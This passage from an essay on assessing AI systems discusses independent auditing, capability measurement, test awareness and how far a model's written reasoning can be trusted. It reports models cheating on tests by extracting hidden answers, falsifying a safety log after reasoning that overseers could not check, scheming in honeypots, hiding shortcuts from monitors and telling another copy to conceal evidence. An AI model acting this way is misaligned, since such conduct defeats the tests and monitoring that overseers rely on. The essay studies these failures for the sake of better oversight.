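Because the researchers assigned plants at random, they could attribute the improvement to the new system as a whole. They could not separate the effects of randomly assigned auditors, central payment, repeat measurements and the bonus, because they introduced the first three together and added the bonus only in the second year. A government that copied just one of these changes might see a much smaller benefit. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

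*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment in Gujarat, which tested whether more frequent review would also help. The experiment doubled the rate of government inspections at a random group of plants, and those plants complied only slightly more often. The extra inspections were assigned at random, while the regulator had been using its judgement to concentrate on the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number assigned at random would have.

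The two experiments suggest that a regulator should assign auditors and select their work for rechecking at random, so that nobody can arrange a friendly auditor or predict which readings will be repeated. They also suggest that it should direct many of its inspections to the places where it expects the most serious problems.

Ghanem and Al-Bander note that in most third-party audits of algorithms, the company under audit pays the auditor. Gujarat's old system worked the same way, as do audits under Local Law 144. The Gujarat experiment shows that legal independence is not enough to make an auditor accurate. It does not show that algorithm auditors falsify their results, since Gujarat's plants and auditors faced different penalties and had different reputations to protect.

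### Which of these conditions hold for general-purpose AI

The informative reviews measured something that a second person could check. A hospital can establish whether a patient had sepsis, and a technician can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. Some failures of general-purpose AI are equally concrete, such as a deleted database or a citation to a nonexistent court case. An assessor can study these failures with much the same methods the sepsis researchers used, and should expect similarly useful results.

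Other failures leave no such record. If a chatbot gives someone poor advice about chest pain, the developer has the conversation and the hospital has the diagnosis, but usually nobody connects the two. Graders then judge whether the answer looked harmful without knowing what happened to the person. Researchers could do better in narrow areas by following people who agreed to share their conversations and medical records, though such a study would reveal little about legal advice or code.

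Denominators are easier to obtain, at least for the developer, which can count its users' conversations. Choosing a unit is difficult because AI sessions, unlike miles driven, vary in size. One session may consist of a greeting and another may involve ten hours of work on a company's servers. If users move from short chats to long tasks, faults per session could rise while faults per hour of work fall. This is another reason for developers to report separate rates for different kinds of use.

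Outsiders usually cannot see these denominators. In New York, nobody knew how many employers used covered tools, and AI companies generally do not publish how many times their agents had access to a customer's files. A law could require companies to disclose such counts without exposing any conversations. Companies could still misreport them, but an assessor could check the counts against billing records or the company's computing use.

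Reviewers in these fields could also compare driverless cars with human drivers, hiring tools with the 0.8 convention, and Gujarat's plants with a legal limit. For an AI agent that works on software, an assessor could use the error rate of human programmers on similar tasks. There is no obvious comparison for a system that does many kinds of work, and a customer who learns that it makes three serious mistakes per 10,000 tasks cannot judge whether to trust it until someone says what rate is acceptable.

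The first version of Epic's model was also easier to assess because it stayed the same while researchers at different hospitals studied it. Wong and colleagues used hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, and their study appeared in 2021. General-purpose systems change much faster than academic researchers publish, so with a similar delay, even an accurate study of a chatbot would describe a version no longer in use. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping old versions available to assessors.

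Checks on auditors should be the easiest condition to meet, since they depend more on rules and money than on science. A regulator could collect fees from developers, assign the assessors itself and pay a second team to repeat part of their work. Gujarat drew a random sample of its plants, but there are too few frontier developers to sample companies usefully, so the second team could recheck randomly chosen items from every audit, such as a test score, a safeguard or a set of graded conversations. For assessors who take no fee but depend on a company's goodwill for access, a legal right of entry would matter more than payment through the regulator.

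Rechecking would work best for claims that depend on saved evidence. A second assessor can regrade the same thousand stored conversations that the first one saw, whereas Gujarat's technicians could not remeasure the previous day's smoke. Rechecking would work less well for a judgement that a model is unlikely to have hidden goals, because two careful assessors could agree and both be wrong.

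## How general capabilities change what assessment can show

An auditor can list everything a hiring tool does, because the tool only produces a score for each applicant. A system with general capability is competent at many tasks, including ones no tester chose, so an assessor can always find more behaviours to check.

An agent with 20 software tools can use them in 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and each combination can serve many purposes. The number of possible misuses also grows as models gain new skills. Before July 2026, few testers would have thought to check whether hundreds of agents would attack another company to learn about a grader that was not running.

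Assessors can test for fewer behaviours if many have a common cause. Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* looked for such causes using honeypots, which are realistic opportunities for a model to misbehave. The researchers placed honeypots in four codebases in real use and gave the models goals that could conflict with their assigned tasks. Goals as different as promoting mechanical pencils and protecting the environment produced substantial scheming. Having a goal mattered more than which goal it was, so assessors may not need a separate test for every goal. But the researchers supplied these goals, so the study doesn't show what goals a model might acquire in training.

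A finding that a model lacks some ability also shortens the list. Developers and assessors have relied heavily on such findings, which are becoming much harder to get.

### Tests that models have outgrown

METR measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time t rises:

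*chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)*

Here b sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, not that the model itself works for two hours.

To put an upper limit on a model's ability, testers need tasks that it usually fails. If b is 1 and the model's horizon is 16 hours, it would still succeed on a third of 32-hour tasks. For it to fail nine times in ten, the tasks would have to take a person 144 hours, which is more than three working weeks.

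Few such tasks exist. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in February METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

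In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but the results did not establish one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended research task. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the general trend in AI progress and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

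Later that month, cheating spoiled the test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
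|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

When a model cheats by taking the answer to a task, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have done the task legitimately. Counting the attempt as a failure may therefore understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, though it seems fairer than counting them either way. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

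METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. So in both June evaluations, METR relied on the trend and the developer to fill a gap in its own tests. That is reasonable while progress is steady, but it would work worst for a model that had jumped well ahead of the trend, which is when an upper limit is most needed.

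Longer tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At the same hourly rate, 50 tasks of 144 hours would cost 4.5 times as much. Those tasks would not stay useful for long either. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original series, and at that rate the time horizon would grow from 16 to 144 hours in about 13 months.

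### Tasks that need judgement

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's November update on public models' abilities relevant to AI research. These abilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

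In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 produce test designs that METR rates "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the best were "clearly below the bar".

These results are encouraging for anyone worried about fully automated research, but they provide only a weak upper limit. A person has to judge each answer, so testers can grade far fewer than when software does the checking. Judges may also disagree or change their standards between rounds. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

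Automatically graded tests tend to overstate how useful models are in ordinary work. OpenAI found that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original tasks. METR's *Notes* include a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the lengths of tasks that models complete with 80 per cent success. It finds that the length projected from benchmarks is 33 times what OpenAI observed internally and 41 times Google's figure, though part of the gap may come from the projection rather than the tests.

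This gap is only limited reassurance for an assessor of dangerous abilities. Models do best on tasks where they can use software to check whether they have succeeded, and some harmful tasks are of this kind. For example, an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, and no one has to judge the quality of the code to find out which.

### How quickly a negative result can expire

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on a much more difficult network, which the institute had hardened against attack without deliberately leaving a way in.

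On December 1, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had compromised the harder network without help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The report came about eight months after a model first beat the easy network and about five months after METR published its evaluation of Sol.

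The test conditions favoured the models. Their safeguards were off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than the institute had intended. This makes the result weak evidence of how well an outside attack would work against a company with alert security staff. If Sol did not have the same extra access, its failures are not strictly comparable with the later successes either. But the models did original security research to get in, so the error alone does not explain their success.

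The old finding about Sol may still be true, but the broader conclusion people drew from it, that no available model could break into a hardened network, no longer holds. Suppose an insurer had relied on that conclusion to write a one-year policy on July 1. By December 1, the conclusion would have been out of date, with seven months of the policy left. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse when a system changes, but that would not have helped here, because the conclusion could become false without any change to Sol. Findings about what attackers can do with AI also need to lapse when someone else releases a stronger model.

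Regular testing can reduce how long people rely on outdated results, but even METR can't test every model. A time-horizon evaluation typically takes one to two weeks or more, and METR has listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a measured horizon.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most for tests of propensity, because a model that recognises such a test may behave well only because it is being tested.

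In November 2026, METR researchers used AI investigators to examine 19 tests of good behaviour and 36 tests of ability. METR reports that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that can tell them apart could work hard on ability tests and be careful on honesty tests, so its ability scores would be accurate but its honesty scores would be too high.

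Experiments support the concern that models behave better when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that suppressing a model's awareness of a test increased its covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness directly. *AutoHoney* also found that awareness usually suppressed scheming, but some models schemed even though they recognised the test.

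A model that gets better at recognising tests can appear to improve between assessments even though its tendencies have not changed. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the tests it recognises and 5 per cent of those it does not. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, the measured rate will be 4.2 per cent. If a later version recognises four-fifths of them, the measured rate will drop to 1.8 per cent, even though that version behaves just as badly as before when it does not suspect a test.

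OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how awareness develops. It studies o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, at several points in its training to see how often the model reasoned about who might be grading or watching it. The paper calls this "metagaming". A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test. For example, it might follow an instruction only because a monitor could catch it disobeying.

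During a stage of training meant only to improve its abilities, o3 became more likely to write that it was probably being tested for good behaviour, with the share of behaviour tests in which it did so rising from 2 to 20.6 per cent. OpenAI had not trained it on any such tests. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length hardly changed. More recent models have shown similar increases in metagaming during training.

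In one experiment, researchers gave a model a set of questions and told it that a high score would prevent its release. The model's reasoning about being tested increased during training. It did not increase when they said that a low score would prevent release. This suggests that awareness of being tested could distort tests of ability too, if a model has an incentive to do badly.

Thinking about a grader did not always make o3 behave better. In several tests, its rate of misbehaviour late in this stage was about the same as at the start, or higher. Sometimes a model correctly guesses that it is being tested for good behaviour but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obeying any instruction. An assessor therefore cannot correct a result just by assuming that every model that recognised the test behaved better because of it.

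In real use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of its staff's sampled Codex conversations and 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT answers. These low rates suggest that models seldom reason about graders during real work, although people could confirm only what the models had written down. Testers can make their tests look more like real work, as OpenAI does by replaying old tasks, but GPT-6 Astra identified a possible test more often in those replays than models had in the original traffic.

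### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Most of this evidence comes from models' written reasoning, which assessors also rely on to find lies and hidden plans. That reasoning is useful only while models write down what influences them.

In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 had a strong incentive to falsify a safety log. Late in its capability training, it misbehaved in 95.2 per cent of attempts and metagamed, or reasoned about the grader, in 54.9 per cent. In the released version, after further training, the figures were 0.7 and 2.7 per cent. The model may have learned to be honest and so no longer needed to think about the grader, or it may have learned to behave well in such tests without writing down why. OpenAI could not yet tell which had happened.

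Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a case in which training made reasoning less revealing. During one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the unmentioned shortcuts, so its reports would have exaggerated any improvement.

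Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. The accident also shows that a developer can apply such pressure unintentionally, as Anthropic found when METR questioned it about the training of Claude Opus 4. An assessor who wants to rely on a model's reasoning therefore also needs to examine how the developer trained the model.

Models may also learn to control their reasoning through training aimed at something else. METR trained four models on a small number of examples in which they followed instructions about how to reason. On different tasks, the share of such instructions they followed rose from 2.9 to 8.8 per cent on average. This is a large increase for so little training, but the models still failed to follow more than nine in ten instructions, so they could not easily have shaped their reasoning as directed.

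Reasoning can become harder to understand even when a model hides nothing. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it. The researchers had to read a lot of the reasoning to notice this. A search for only words like "test" and "evaluation" would have missed many of these passages.

For now, an admission in a model's reasoning is strong evidence of misbehaviour, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of good behaviour. Assessors can find out how much weaker by identifying misbehaviour from the model's actions and then counting how often its reasoning mentioned it, as Google's figures allow. If that share falls from one version to the next, assessors should put less trust in reasoning that mentions no misbehaviour. This check works only for misbehaviour that actions reveal, such as editing a test, and not for a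 goal the model has not yet acted on.

### Whether past behaviour predicts behaviour under new conditions

METR and Apollo Research think outside assessors can keep uncertainty about general-purpose systems manageable by reviewing them often, tracking trends, and getting access to models while developers are still training and using them internally. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR asks assessors to study three things inside a company: whether training may be suppressing evidence of misbehaviour worse than the incidents already found, whether agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

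The case for relying on trends is fairly good. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same error affects every model, so it largely cancels out when an assessor compares models. But if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

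Time horizon is also an uneven measure of ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results from 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model's time horizon can rise quickly through such a range without a comparable gain in ability, and nobody knows whether similar ranges exist among the longest tasks.

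Even a good trend can give a poor forecast. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, up from about five. By late February, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. If that estimate was right, more than half of the year's expected doublings had happened in under six weeks. In March, Cotra called the January forecasts much too conservative.

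A trend in average ability also does little to predict performance on a particular task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even an assessor who knew the horizon exactly could not have predicted which group a given task would fall into. Similarly, results on the harder simulated network went from no successes for one model to success in every completed run for later models.

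The opposing view is that no record of past behaviour can provide much evidence about a system with new powers or opportunities. If a model has never had access to a bank account, its clean record puts no limit on how often it would steal from one. If it had access in 50 of 100,000 sessions and stole nothing, the rule of three shows only that the rate of theft is probably below about 6 per cent of sessions with access.

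The objection is stronger for a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. Apollo Research argues that a model able to deceive could compromise tests of its other abilities, such as hacking. An OpenAI test gives this concern some support. OpenAI asked a version of o3, taken from late in the training meant to improve its abilities, to copy its private answers for a safety board. The model reasoned, "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie". A model that behaves well only because it is checked could stop doing so wherever it believes nobody keeps records.

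However, many forecasts based on past behaviour have succeeded, so it is still useful evidence. By replaying conversations, OpenAI predicted fairly well how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary chats, and predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more unwanted actions as an agent. The *AutoHoney* results also suggest that misbehaviour follows patterns that carry over from one goal to another. These successes all concern conditions that assessors could observe or imitate, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that gains control of something no earlier model has controlled.

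METR is somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. Its cheating was easy to see, and OpenAI's monitoring found cases in which it tried to deceive people or get around restrictions. METR argues that if OpenAI could catch these, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. That seems right if a model makes no more effort to hide those tendencies than Sol made to hide this misconduct. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would catch misconduct that a model hides carefully, and Sol had also told another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

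METR says it might become more worried if future models show far fewer faults, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A sceptic could object that METR would then be worried whatever it found, but METR can answer this objection with evidence about how the faults disappeared. If they became rarer after a developer trained the model on examples its monitors had caught, the model might have learned to evade those monitors. That explanation would be less likely if the training never used the monitors' results.

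Only someone who can see the training can make this distinction, which is the best argument for the access that METR and Apollo want. In the test with the safety log, an assessor who tested only the released version of o3 would have seen it misbehave in fewer than one attempt in 100, and would not have known that the earlier version did so in 95 per cent of attempts. Testing both versions would have let the assessor ask which part of the later training lowered the rate. But the public may never see the evidence that such access produces, as with much of METR's study of Anthropic's research speed.

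Assessors can also reduce uncertainty about new powers by having developers grant them gradually. An agent might first control payments of up to $10 for a few hundred customers, and the developer would raise the limit only after an assessor had checked the records. This makes an unfamiliar condition familiar while little money is at risk. It should work well for faults that appear regardless of the stakes, but it would not catch a model that stole only when the sum was large enough.
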